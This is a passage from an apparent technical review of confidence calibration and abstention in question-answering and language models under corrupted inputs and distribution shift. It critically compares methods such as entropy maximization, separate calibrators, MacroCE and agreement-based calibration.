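The 38-point drop in the human score may not be due entirely to the shuffling. Shinoda and colleagues gave each of 200 shuffled examples to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but they took the human score of 91.2 for intact passages from the SQuAD leaderboard. The workers might have scored below 91.2 even on intact passages, since the crowdworkers in the experiment by Feng and colleagues scored only 80.58 on intact SQuAD questions.

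A careful reader should be able to answer most of the shuffled questions. Sugawara and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of SQuAD questions need only one sentence of the passage. Their model lost 1.3% of its score on SQuAD when the sentences were shuffled, compared with 15.6% on HotpotQA, where questions combine information from several places. With better human data, the two views might lead to much the same confidence here.

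### Damage that people cannot see

Recommendations for a model's confidence differ widely when damage confuses the model but doesn't affect people. Wu and colleagues studied such damage in 2020 by testing BERT-large and BiDAF, an older network that they combined with ELMo word representations, on passages from SQuAD and TriviaQA. In models trained on clean text, swapping characters for lookalike symbols caused the most errors, followed by word replacement and then paraphrasing. Readers could not see the character swaps, but a model processes a word with one swapped character as a different word.

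Lookalike characters lowered the models' confidence more than the other two changes did. This is the right direction if confidence should follow accuracy, since the models handle lookalike characters worst. By the human standard, though, a model should stay fully confident on this text.

Wu and colleagues measure confidence as one minus the normalized entropy, which requires a probability for every word in the passage. Their BERT software returned probabilities only for the chosen start and end words, so they divided the remaining probability equally among the other words. In a 100-word passage, a top probability of 0.6 then gives a confidence of 0.45. If the remaining 0.4 had all been on one other word, the confidence would have been 0.85.

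Dividing the remaining probability equally among the other answers always gives the lowest confidence compatible with the top probability. Wu and colleagues report that BERT was less confident in its errors than BiDAF, but they used this approximation only for BERT and had the full distributions for BiDAF, so the approximation may explain part of the difference.

They also trained models on altered passages with the original answers. This reduced errors on lookalike characters but made no clear difference for the other two changes. The models tended to be confident in their remaining errors. When BERT was trained on clean text, its confidence in wrong answers on character-swapped SQuAD passages ranged from 0 to 1, but when the whole training set was altered, it was above 0.8. Keeping the original label, as Hase and colleagues did, evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration.

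In another test, Wu and colleagues generated paraphrases that had to avoid the five words most important to the model's answer. F1 on 1,000 SQuAD questions fell from 89.96 to 84.55. One question was who led the Broncos with 105 receptions. The answer in the original passage is Demaryius Thomas, but the paraphrase describes him as "leading a team of 1,304 yards" and leaves out the receptions. The model switched its answer to Emmanuel Sanders. The paraphrase had removed most of the evidence, so a good model would have become less confident, but Wu and colleagues count this as a successful attack.

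### Recovery in current language models

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how language models answer correctly from damaged prompts. They began with a controlled experiment in which knowledge of the world could not help. They trained two small networks to continue clean number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52, where each gap is one larger than the last. At test time they overwrote 10% to 90% of the numbers, but never the last one, because the next number depends on it.

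When numbers were overwritten with zeros, the larger network, with 4 million parameters, gave the right continuation 94.9% of the time at 10% corruption, 67.0% at 30%, and 22.6% at 50%.

Garg and Beck then compared the network's internal state at the point of prediction for clean and corrupted versions of each sequence, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity stayed near 0.95 through all the layers when the network answered correctly, but fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. Because the network computes its output probabilities from that last state, its confidence should hardly change when it recovers the answer.

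They went on to test five open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters: Gemma-3-1B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B. The questions came from SQuAD and from two multiple-choice sets, one on science and one on common sense. The researchers damaged the prompts in four ways:

- deleting words
- replacing words with function words such as "the" and "of"
- scrambling the letters inside words
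- inserting irrelevant sentences such as "Fish swim."

The corruption was meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, so the answer choices, the instructions and the words of the answer in the passage were protected. This protection sometimes failed. In one example, the question is what percentage of Egyptians polled supported the death penalty for leaving Islam. The original passage gives the figure as 84%, but word replacement turned it into "and%". The answer can no longer be recovered from the corrupted passage, so a wrong response is not evidence of how well the model can repair text.

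Garg and Beck call an input repaired if the model answers it correctly despite the damage. Depending on the analysis, this means an exact match, an F1 of at least 0.5, or the same output as for the clean prompt. The last criterion also counts answers that were wrong both times. The repair rate fell steadily as the damage increased. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and adding irrelevant sentences did the least. The damage affected SQuAD questions more than the multiple-choice ones.

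The experiment trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal states before they answered. The probes distinguished damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.96 to 1.00, but were less accurate at predicting whether a model would answer wrongly, with an average AUROC of 0.78. The second figure may overstate how well the probes predict errors, because it pools light and heavy damage, and a probe can do fairly well just by recognising heavy damage. The experiment did not measure the models' confidence, either as token probability or as stated by the models.

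The gap between the two results is a good reason not to lower confidence on every input that looks damaged. A model may easily recognise damage that is a poor predictor of whether its answer is right.

The probes could still help decide which answers to check. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught 16% to 33% of the failures, depending on the model, and 58% to 77% of the flagged inputs were failures. These ranges imply that the models failed on very roughly 17% to 47% of the damaged prompts, and so answered more than half correctly.

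Fine-tuning improved recovery. Garg and Beck trained the larger number network on sequences with half the numbers overwritten, using the clean sequences as labels. Afterward, it could still get half its answers right at 90% corruption, up from 40% before, while its accuracy on clean sequences fell from 99.9% to 99.7%. Training at 90% corruption cut clean accuracy to 60.0%. Llama-3-8B also became more robust after training on damaged prompts, especially on SQuAD questions, but no single level of damage worked best.

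### A penalty for unstable but confident answers

Entropy maximization treats all corrupted inputs alike. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a more selective loss, which applies only if a model's output is unstable and its entropy is too low to reflect that. They define the sensitivity of an input x as

S(x) = average over x′ of D(p(· | x), p(· | x′))

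where x′ is a slightly altered version with the same meaning, such as a paraphrase, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The loss is the average over the training inputs of

max(0, S(x) − λH(x))

where H(x) is the entropy of the output on the unaltered input. With λ = 1, an input with a sensitivity of 0.34 and an entropy of 0.02 adds 0.32 to the loss. One with a sensitivity of 0.11 and an entropy of 0.14 adds nothing. Training can lower the loss by making the output more stable or by raising its entropy. The full objective also includes the usual loss on correct answers and a separate penalty on sensitivity.

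If D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. With λ = 1, the loss then does not reward raising entropy above 0.69 nats, the entropy of an even choice between two answers. By contrast, blanket entropy maximization drove entropy to 11.9 nats in the training by Shinoda and colleagues.

The loss ties confidence to stability, even though a model can be consistently wrong. On passages with shuffled sentences, it would probably leave BERT's confidence alone, since BERT's output there was already stable. But it would also miss many of the nonsense questions of Feng and colleagues, because cutting the questions down had hardly changed the model's output. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that their score gives no signal when the meaning changes and the output doesn't.

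Their theoretical case is weak. They argue that mixing a model's output with a uniform distribution makes the model less sensitive but also less accurate. Averaging probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with a uniform distribution gives 0.7 and 0.3, which leaves the top answer unchanged and raises only the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities. RoBERTa's collapse on shuffled sentences is better evidence against blanket entropy maximization, because that training did change which answers scored highest.

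The paper's main theorem states that the score bounds a model's risk under the worst alteration of an input. The proof replaces the largest change in output with the average change, which can be much smaller, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

They tested the method on question answering, sentence-pair inference and text classification. The results for question answering were:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered inputs | ECE | AUROC |
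|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.2% | 61.8% | 0.142 | 0.621 |
| Ordinary, with temperature scaling | 74.2% | 61.8% | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Adversarial training | 73.1% | 69.8% | 0.157 | 0.634 |
| Full method | 74.8% | 73.1% | 0.058 | 0.741 |
| Full method without the new loss | 74.6% | 70.2% | 0.079 | 0.692 |

The last row keeps the separate penalty on sensitivity, which alone produced three quarters of the improvement in ECE. Hiremath and Hiremath did not include entropy maximization in the comparison, so the experiments don't show whether their selective loss is better than it. They also don't name the model or the datasets, so nobody can check the results. At least one example contains an error. For a question about the capital of France, they report a confidence of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.02, but a top probability of 0.98 implies an entropy of at least 0.098 nats.

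### Degraded video and missing video

It is often hard to tell whether an edit to a text has obscured the evidence or removed it, but the two are easier to separate in video. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 five-choice questions about short clips, normally with 15 to 18 frames from each. Heavy image compression, which degraded every frame but removed none, raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 24.2%. Keeping only six frames raised it to 27.4%.

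Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't detect when evidence is missing, because its median stated confidence was 0.9 both with all the frames and with six. In a separate run, Ortiz asked for just the letter of the answer and recorded its token probability. In two further conditions, six frames came from only the first or second half of the clip.

| Frames | Accuracy, stated-confidence prompt | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy, letter-only prompt | Mean token probability |
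|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18, whole clip | 76.4% | 0.818 | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole clip | 72.6% | 0.786 | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half | 74.3% | 0.792 | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half | 74.7% | 0.800 | 78.7% | 0.872 |

The model's calibration worsened only slightly. With six frames from the whole clip, its stated confidence fell by 3.2 points and its accuracy by 3.8, so its overconfidence rose from about 5 points to about 6. At a confidence threshold of 0.71, the share of questions the system answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, and its error rate on them stayed at about 9%. Ortiz illustrates the problem with a question about two dogs that the model got wrong from six frames. Its confidence was 0.70, so that threshold would have rejected the answer.

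Ortiz judges confidence by a different standard, the "warrant", which is the accuracy that the best possible predictor could reach from the same frames. Ortiz's experiments don't estimate the warrant, but compare the small fall in confidence with the 67% cut in frames. A proportional fall would have lowered mean stated confidence to about 0.27, although the model was still right 73% of the time. The best possible predictor would be right at least that often, so the warrant is at least 0.73 and doesn't justify such a fall. Ortiz acknowledges that many of the frames may be redundant.

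The token probabilities are better evidence of overconfidence. When the model saw only half of the clip, its accuracy with the letter-only prompt fell by 4 to 5 points but its mean token probability changed by no more than one point, so its overconfidence rose from about 5 points to almost 9.

Although the overall error rate at the 0.71 threshold was steady, results also differed by kind of question. With six frames, the system answered 40% of questions about the order of events instead of 53%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 83.0% to 92.5%. It still answered 81% of descriptive questions, but its accuracy on those fell from 92.6% to 86.4%. There were only 100 questions of each kind, so that fall represents five fewer correct answers.

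## Separate confidence models for questions from unfamiliar datasets

Entropy maximization takes an answer and its confidence from the same scores, so lowering the confidence can also change the answer, as happened to RoBERTa on Natural Questions. Kamath and colleagues separated the two by leaving a fine-tuned BERT unchanged and training a much smaller second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. The system shows the answer only if the calibrator's estimate of the probability that it is right is high enough.

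### Source, known and unknown data

Users of a search engine or voice assistant ask some questions like those in its training data and some unlike them. Its developers can't foresee everything people will ask, but they can collect a few questions from another source. The experiment therefore uses three distributions:

- The source distribution is SQuAD, which supplies BERT's training questions.
- The known distribution is another dataset, which supplies 2,000 labelled questions for the calibrator.
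- The unknown distribution is a further dataset that appears only in the test.

The test set is a mixture,

p_test = α p_source + (1 − α) p_unknown

with α = 1/2, or 4,000 questions from each side. HotpotQA, NewsQA, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SearchQA took turns as the known and the unknown dataset. That makes 20 pairs, and the main results are averages over them.

An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer. BERT-base answered 81.0% of SQuAD questions correctly, but its accuracy was between 40% and 49% on four of the other datasets and 18.0% on SearchQA.

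The calibrator is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its seven features are the length of the passage, the length of BERT's answer, and the five highest probabilities that BERT gives to any answer. Its training label is 1 if BERT was right and 0 if wrong. The researchers trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from the known dataset, and used another 400 of each to choose its settings. They used SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on, because BERT's accuracy on its own training examples would have been misleadingly high.

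### Coverage at a fixed accuracy

| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, with BERT also trained on the known dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

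Most of the gain in coverage at 80% accuracy came from having a calibrator at all. Training the calibrator on questions from a second dataset added only 2.4 points. Using those questions to train BERT instead was less effective, giving 51.8% coverage. When the 2,000 extra questions came from the same dataset as the test, they were more useful for training BERT, because it could then learn to answer such questions better.

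The last row shows the best result any confidence model could achieve with BERT's answers. BERT answered about 59.9% of the mixed questions correctly. A perfect ranking would put all of those first and then include wrong answers until they made up a fifth of the answers given, for a coverage of 59.9 / 0.8 = 74.9%.

Kamath and colleagues got closer to this ceiling with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They ran BERT 30 times on each question with different parts off and averaged the probabilities. The average alone gave a coverage of 57.5%, and a calibrator that used it reached 60.0%, but this took about 30 times as much computation.

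The calibrator beat BERT's top probability for every pair of datasets. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both take their passages from the web, helped each other most. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, and Kamath and colleagues attribute this to its multi-step questions.

Passage length was an important feature. Removing it lowered coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%. Removing BERT's top probability lowered coverage only to 55.5%, because the next four probabilities carry much of the same information, but removing all five lowered it to 24.6%. A longer passage contains more possible wrong answers, which is a good reason for lower confidence. But length also differs between datasets, so the calibrator may partly be using it to guess which dataset a question came from. That would mislead it on a new dataset with short passages and hard questions, and HotpotQA may be such a case.

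### Correct answers that the threshold withholds

Adding a calibrator can't change BERT's accuracy on clean SQuAD questions, because BERT's parameters stay the same and it selects the same spans. If the system shows every answer, 81.0% are right, but if it applies a confidence threshold, users no longer see every answer.

On 1,000 test questions, 500 of them from SQuAD, BERT would have the right answer to about 599. If the system used BERT's top probability with a threshold that gives 80% accuracy, it would answer 482 questions, about 386 of them correctly, and withhold 213 right answers. With the calibrator at the same accuracy, it would answer 561 questions, about 449 of them correctly, and withhold 150 right answers.

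Many of the withheld answers are to familiar questions. Kamath and colleagues' breakdown by dataset implies that users get right answers to roughly 275 of the 500 SQuAD questions when the system uses its top probability to decide which questions to answer, 337 when it uses the calibrator, and 405 when it answers everything. The top-probability and calibrator systems answer about the same number of unfamiliar questions, 185 and 182. So the calibrator's advantage comes almost entirely from SQuAD questions that the top-probability system must refuse to keep its overall accuracy at 80%.

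An experiment that reports only BERT's unchanged accuracy therefore leaves out a real cost on clean data. Coverage on clean questions would reveal it.

### Errors that cancel in a pooled average

BERT's top probability performs poorly on the mixture because the same probability corresponds to different accuracies on different datasets. When the top probability was 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% elsewhere.

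Suppose that 100 answers from each side have a confidence of 0.6. Then 80 + 45 = 125 of the 200 are right, a pooled accuracy of 62.5%:

| Answers with confidence 0.6 | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from SQuAD | 80% | +20 points |
| 100 from an unfamiliar dataset | 45% | −15 points |
| All 200 | 62.5% | +2.5 points |

This bin adds almost nothing to the ECE of the pooled data, although BERT is badly underconfident on the SQuAD half and overconfident on the other. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 17.5 points when the halves are measured separately. A user who wants 80% accuracy should accept the SQuAD answers and reject the others, but a confidence threshold can't separate them. A single temperature can't correct both groups either. A calibrator can treat the groups differently because it uses other features besides confidence.

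This also explains why the calibrator had almost no advantage over the top probability when the test questions all came from SQuAD or all came from an unfamiliar dataset, rather than a mixture of the two.

Some of the miscalibration comes from how answers are graded. SQuAD's test questions have several reference answers but its training questions have only one, so BERT is marked right more often than its training would suggest. When Kamath and colleagues allowed only one reference answer, BERT's top probability was well calibrated on SQuAD but still too high on other datasets. They also read 100 TriviaQA answers that were marked wrong even though a calibrator trained with NewsQA was confident in them. In 62 cases, BERT had given a valid alternative or a slightly different span.

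### Rejecting every unfamiliar question

A system could also abstain whenever a question looks unfamiliar. Even with a perfect detector, it would answer only the 500 SQuAD questions out of the 1,000, with 81% accuracy, and discard about 195 right answers to the rest. Its 50% coverage would be slightly higher than with BERT's top probability but clearly lower than the calibrator's 56.1%.

Real detectors make mistakes. Kamath and colleagues trained the same kind of random forest, on the same features and questions, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. When they used its output as the confidence score, coverage at 80% accuracy was only 37.9%.

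Outlier exposure builds this kind of detection into the main model. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers to minimize

average over familiar x of −ln f_y(x) + λ × average over outliers x′ of −(1/K) Σₖ ln fₖ(x′)

where fₖ is the probability of class k, y is the correct class and K is the number of classes. Like the entropy term of Feng and colleagues, the second term is best when the output on x′ is perfectly even. It pushes harder on a model that is very sure of itself, though. If two classes have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, its gradient on the lower raw score is about eleven times that of the entropy.

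The method is good at detecting outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on three text classifiers, using Wikipedia sentences as the training outliers and other kinds of text as the test outliers. The AUROC for distinguishing outliers from familiar text rose from 0.827 to 0.977 for the classifier of newsgroup posts, from 0.821 to 0.993 for the classifier of questions and from 0.616 to 0.893 for the classifier of film reviews.

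They also tried making outliers by adding noise to training images, but the network memorized the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. The Wikipedia sentences also worked less well until preprocessing made them resemble the classifier's own text, because the network could otherwise rely on superficial differences. Shinoda and colleagues' corrupted SQuAD passages are artificial outliers too, which may be why training on them transferred poorly.

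High entropy is the right target for Hendrycks and colleagues because their outliers have no correct class. For example, no film-review label is correct for an encyclopedia entry. But an unfamiliar question does have a correct answer, and BERT finds it 45% of the time on HotpotQA. Training BERT to spread its probability evenly across possible answers to such questions would penalize it for being confident even when it is right. The calibrator instead learns from labels that record whether each of BERT's answers is right.

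### Using the question's text and the search scores

A calibrator given only seven numbers has very little information about the question itself. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, added a vector of 768 numbers, the average of BERT's final-layer vectors over the question and passage. They also translated each passage into French or German and back, and added the average vector for the paraphrase. Their calibrator used boosted decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

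They trained it on SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested it on the other four datasets:

| Calibrator's features | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's top probability | 0.667 | 45.9% |
| 17 features based on those of Kamath and colleagues, including dropout | 0.692 | 51.5% |
| The same, with question and passage vectors | 0.704 | 56.5% |
| The same, with vectors for the paraphrased passage as well | 0.721 | 57.6% |

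These coverages are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the test contained no SQuAD questions.

A calibrator can do fairly well without any information from the answering model. Zhang and colleagues trained one on vectors from a general-purpose BERT that represent only the question and passage. On unfamiliar datasets, it correctly predicted whether the answer was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the 17 features and 56.8% for the top probability.

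The vectors may also distinguish datasets better than they distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues plotted them for SQuAD and HotpotQA, a straight line nearly separated the two datasets, while right and wrong answers overlapped. The full set of features also helped more when the calibrator had trained on the kind of input it was tested on. On SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence added, these features raised coverage from 25.4% to 37.3% if the calibrator had trained on such passages, but only from 24.7% to 27.5% if it had trained on ordinary questions.

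Large language models have the same problem. *No Answer Needed* (2025) used linear classifiers on a model's internal state to predict, before the model answered, whether it would be right. Every classifier worked reasonably well on its own dataset but unevenly on others, and most of the patterns learned from small datasets had little in common. Some classifiers had apparently learned cues that go with correctness in only one dataset.

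Many systems first have to find a passage, and the search provides further evidence about the answer. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, studied systems with a retriever, which selects documents, and a reader, which extracts or writes the answer. The probability of an answer a to a question q is

P(a | q) = Σ_D P(D | q) × P(a | q, D)

where D is a set of retrieved documents. Readers usually train only on passages that contain the answer, so they stay confident when the passage is irrelevant. Calibrating the reader alone leaves that problem in place.

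An extractive system had an ECE of 37.1% on Natural Questions before calibration. Temperature scaling of the reader reduced this to 8.6%. Fitting separate temperatures for the retriever and the reader gave 10.3%, while fitting the two together to maximize the probability of the final answers gave 2.9%. Separate fitting does worse because a retriever's training data usually counts a passage as relevant whenever it contains the answer's words. For example, a passage saying that a world cup will be "held in England" would count as evidence that England won.

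Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested selective prediction with TriviaQA questions mixed in, after calibrating a system on Natural Questions alone. As the share of TriviaQA questions rose, the area under the risk-coverage curve got much worse for the uncalibrated system but stayed fairly steady for the calibrated ones. The best calibrator used boosted trees. On a system that generates its answers, it lowered confidence by 46% in wrong answers, but also by 38% in right ones.

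### Low calibration error from uninformative confidence

Lowering confidence on every answer can be enough to make the ECE look good. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) trained a retriever and a BERT reader on Natural Questions and tested them on other datasets. On HotpotQA, only 24.5% of the answers were right, and most had far too high a confidence. Temperature scaling moved every answer's confidence to between 0.1 and 0.5. The ECE fell sharply, but right and wrong answers were now in the same few confidence bins.

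To show how easy it is to get a low ECE, the researchers gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the system's accuracy on held-out Natural Questions. This method had the lowest ECE of all those they tested, on both the familiar and the unfamiliar dataset.

They propose another measure, the macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE:

MacroCE = ½ × (average of 1 − c over right answers + average of c over wrong answers)

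where c is the confidence in an answer. Rearranged, it is

MacroCE = ½ × (1 − (average confidence in right answers − average confidence in wrong answers))

Any constant confidence therefore scores 0.5, whatever its value.

The paper's own method, ConsCal, saves five versions of the model during training and compares their answers. If enough versions agree with the final version's answer, that answer gets a confidence of 1, and otherwise it gets 0. When asked who sang "You'll Be a Woman Soon" in *Pulp Fiction*, earlier versions correctly answered Urge Overkill, but the final version answered Neil Diamond with a confidence of 0.93. Temperature scaling lowered that confidence to 0.58, and ConsCal lowered it to 0.

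The table gives both measures in percent, and lower is better:

| Method | Natural Questions, ECE | Natural Questions, MacroCE | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 30.4 | 44.5 | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 2.0 | 50.0 | 11.3 | 50.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.7 | 42.5 | 13.7 | 45.6 |
| Classifier with hand-made features | 52.3 | 45.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
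| ConsCal | 33.1 | 31.7 | 41.3 | 39.0 |

On HotpotQA, average confidence was only 9 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones after temperature scaling, compared with 22 points after ConsCal. Rounding the original confidences to 0 or 1 gave a MacroCE of 53.2 on Natural Questions and 44.4 on HotpotQA, so rounding alone does not produce this gain. Five models trained from different random seeds did nearly as well as ConsCal, with a MacroCE of 32.2 on Natural Questions and 41.0 on HotpotQA.

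The criticism of the ECE is sound, but MacroCE has a serious flaw of its own, because it rewards extreme confidence. Suppose an answer has confidence c and probability q of being right, and the system's overall accuracy is a. The expected MacroCE is linear in c, so the value of c that minimizes it is 1 if q is greater than a, and 0 if q is smaller. With an overall accuracy of 35%, an answer that has a 40% chance of being right should get a confidence of 1. A user who took that number literally would be wrong most of the time. Si and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need intermediate confidence. MacroCE also penalizes a narrow range of confidence, even when every right answer ranks above every wrong one. If every right answer had a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 would separate them without error, but MacroCE would still be 30%, about the same as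 ConsCal's score on Natural Questions.

Si and colleagues also tested whether people benefit from seeing the system's confidence. Twenty annotators, five for each kind of display, judged whether the system's answers to 100 questions were correct. Their F1 was 0.46 with no confidence shown, 0.48 with the original confidence, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. Following ConsCal alone would have scored 0.64. The three confidence displays rank in the same order by MacroCE, but temperature scaling helped people more than its small improvement in MacroCE would suggest.

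### Agreement between repeated answers

Distribution shift still worsens calibration in language models much newer than BERT. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models and applied temperature scaling. Their ECE was 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar data and 0.08 to 0.17 on data from other domains.

ConsCal needs versions of a model saved during training, which people who use a finished language model rarely have. They can instead sample several answers and check whether these agree, but drawing many samples takes a lot of compute. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, sample only two answers for each calibration question and one for each question in deployment. Their method does not require knowing the correct answers to any of these questions.

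For each calibration question, the model writes one answer and then another, and the researchers record B = 1 if the two agree and B = 0 if they don't. One such record is a poor guide to one question. If the model would repeat its answer 70% of the time, B is still 1 or 0. Averaged over many questions, however, the records are accurate:

E[B | U] = E[S | U]

Here U is any score calculated from the first answer, such as its token probability, and S is the true rate at which the model would repeat that answer. Among questions with similar scores, the share of agreeing pairs approaches the average repeat rate.

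The researchers first train a simple classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal state at the end of its answer. They then apply isotonic regression to fresh pairs, fitting a step function that never decreases and converts the classifier's score into an observed rate of agreement. A variant that needs less compute skips the classifier and applies isotonic regression directly to the token probability.

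Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, on mathematics and up to six of them on factual questions. The figures are ECEs against the correct answers, with calibration questions from the test dataset or from another one:

| Source of confidence | Factual questions, same dataset | Factual questions, other dataset | Mathematics, same dataset | Mathematics, other dataset |
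|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| Stated confidence | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Agreement, from token probability | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.140 |
| Agreement, from the classifier | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| Agreement among 100 samples of each test question | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.037 | 0.035 |

The methods in three of the rows use no calibration questions, so their results hardly change between columns. The variant that needs less computation performed best on factual questions from the same dataset, but its error nearly doubled on another dataset, and in mathematics it became worse than the uncorrected token probability. The relation between token probability and agreement evidently differs between datasets. The classifier worsened less, though in mathematics its advantage over the token probability almost disappeared.

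Even with 100 sampled answers per test question, the ECE on factual questions was still about 0.14, because models often repeat the same wrong answer. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only the repeat rate, not correctness, and it no longer holds when the calibration and test questions come from different distributions.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set confidence thresholds meant to guarantee a maximum error rate. The system answered no questions when it moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, and the paper concludes that such thresholds can't transfer between these datasets. But thresholds based on TriviaQA examples alone gave the same result, so the required error rate may have been too strict to meet on TriviaQA even without transfer.

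### Specialist medical questions

Recalibration can correct confidence that is too high or too low, but it needs confidence to differ between right and wrong answers. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such difference on hard medical questions.

They studied adaptive retrieval, in which a model's confidence decides whether it searches for documents. The model first answers from memory. If its top option leads the next one by a large enough margin of probability, the answer stands. Otherwise the system retrieves five documents and the model answers again. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, and 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three datasets:

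| Dataset | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy when always searching | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Searching helped most on the specialist questions, where the margin ranked right answers above wrong ones about half the time.

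On a subset of 200 specialist questions, four other signals did no better. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.522, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. The top probability, the entropy and the model's stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.39, as did the margin on this subset, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. But only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, so the standard error of an AUROC is nearly 0.06 and the difference between 0.39 and 0.5 could be chance.

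She and her colleagues then tried to correct the margin. One correction, borrowed from *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), weighted each question by how closely it resembled those in MedQA. Another stretched the ranks of the margins, which could not have improved AUROC because AUROC depends only on order. The best result was an AUROC of 0.507. Unlike Kamath and colleagues, they did not train a separate model on examples of right and wrong answers, so such a model might still find a signal elsewhere.

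Guessing partly explains the low AUROC of 0.506. Each specialist question has up to ten options, so blind guessing gets about 10% right. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, an accuracy of 14.8% means it knew about 5% and nearly two thirds of its right answers were luck. No confidence signal can tell lucky guesses from wrong ones, so under this simple assumption even ideal confidence would have an AUROC of only about 0.68. The observed value is well below that.

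AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, but she and colleagues describe the higher AUROCs as good calibration. A model that gave every specialist answer a confidence of 0.148 would be perfectly calibrated and still have an AUROC of 0.5. Almost any threshold would then send every question to the search system, which was the best policy on this dataset. So failing to rank answers is harmful mainly if confidence also stays high when accuracy falls sharply.

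Guessing can't explain the results for five newer and larger models, which answered 30.5% to 57.5% of 200 specialist questions correctly from memory. The researchers asked these models to state their confidence:

| Model | Accuracy on MedXpertQA | AUROC on MedQA | AUROC on MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 57.5% | 0.869 | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.0% | 0.842 | 0.538 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.0% | 0.542 | 0.408 |
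| MiniMax-M2.5 | 31.0% | 0.815 | 0.532 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.5% | 0.461 | 0.493 |

She and her colleagues conclude that all five models show the same pattern. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, though, stated confidence was already close to useless on the easier exam, so the difficulty of the specialist questions can't be the main cause. The MedQA figures are also uncertain because the models made so few mistakes there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made only eight. MiniMax-M2.5 made 26, so its fall from 0.815 to 0.532 is the firmest evidence that confidence can lose its value on harder questions.

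## Passages that do not contain the answer

When a search system fails to find the answer to a question, it usually returns a fluent passage on the right subject. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, paired with a passage containing the birth date of his son, Robert Todd Lincoln. The passage has a matching surname and a date, but a model that must rely on it should decline to answer.

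Such passages are a harder test than empty or scrambled ones. A model can detect an empty passage from its length, a scrambled one from its broken word sequences, and one on an unrelated subject from its vocabulary, but to reject the passage about Lincoln's son, it has to compare the question with the information in the text.

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found that easy cases can be detected early in a network. They took reasoning problems based on two observations and replaced both observations with unrelated text. A simple score computed from the network's internal state at layer 11 separated altered problems from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.905. They consider layer 11 too early for a judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient, and attribute the separation to surface traces of the edit.

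### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

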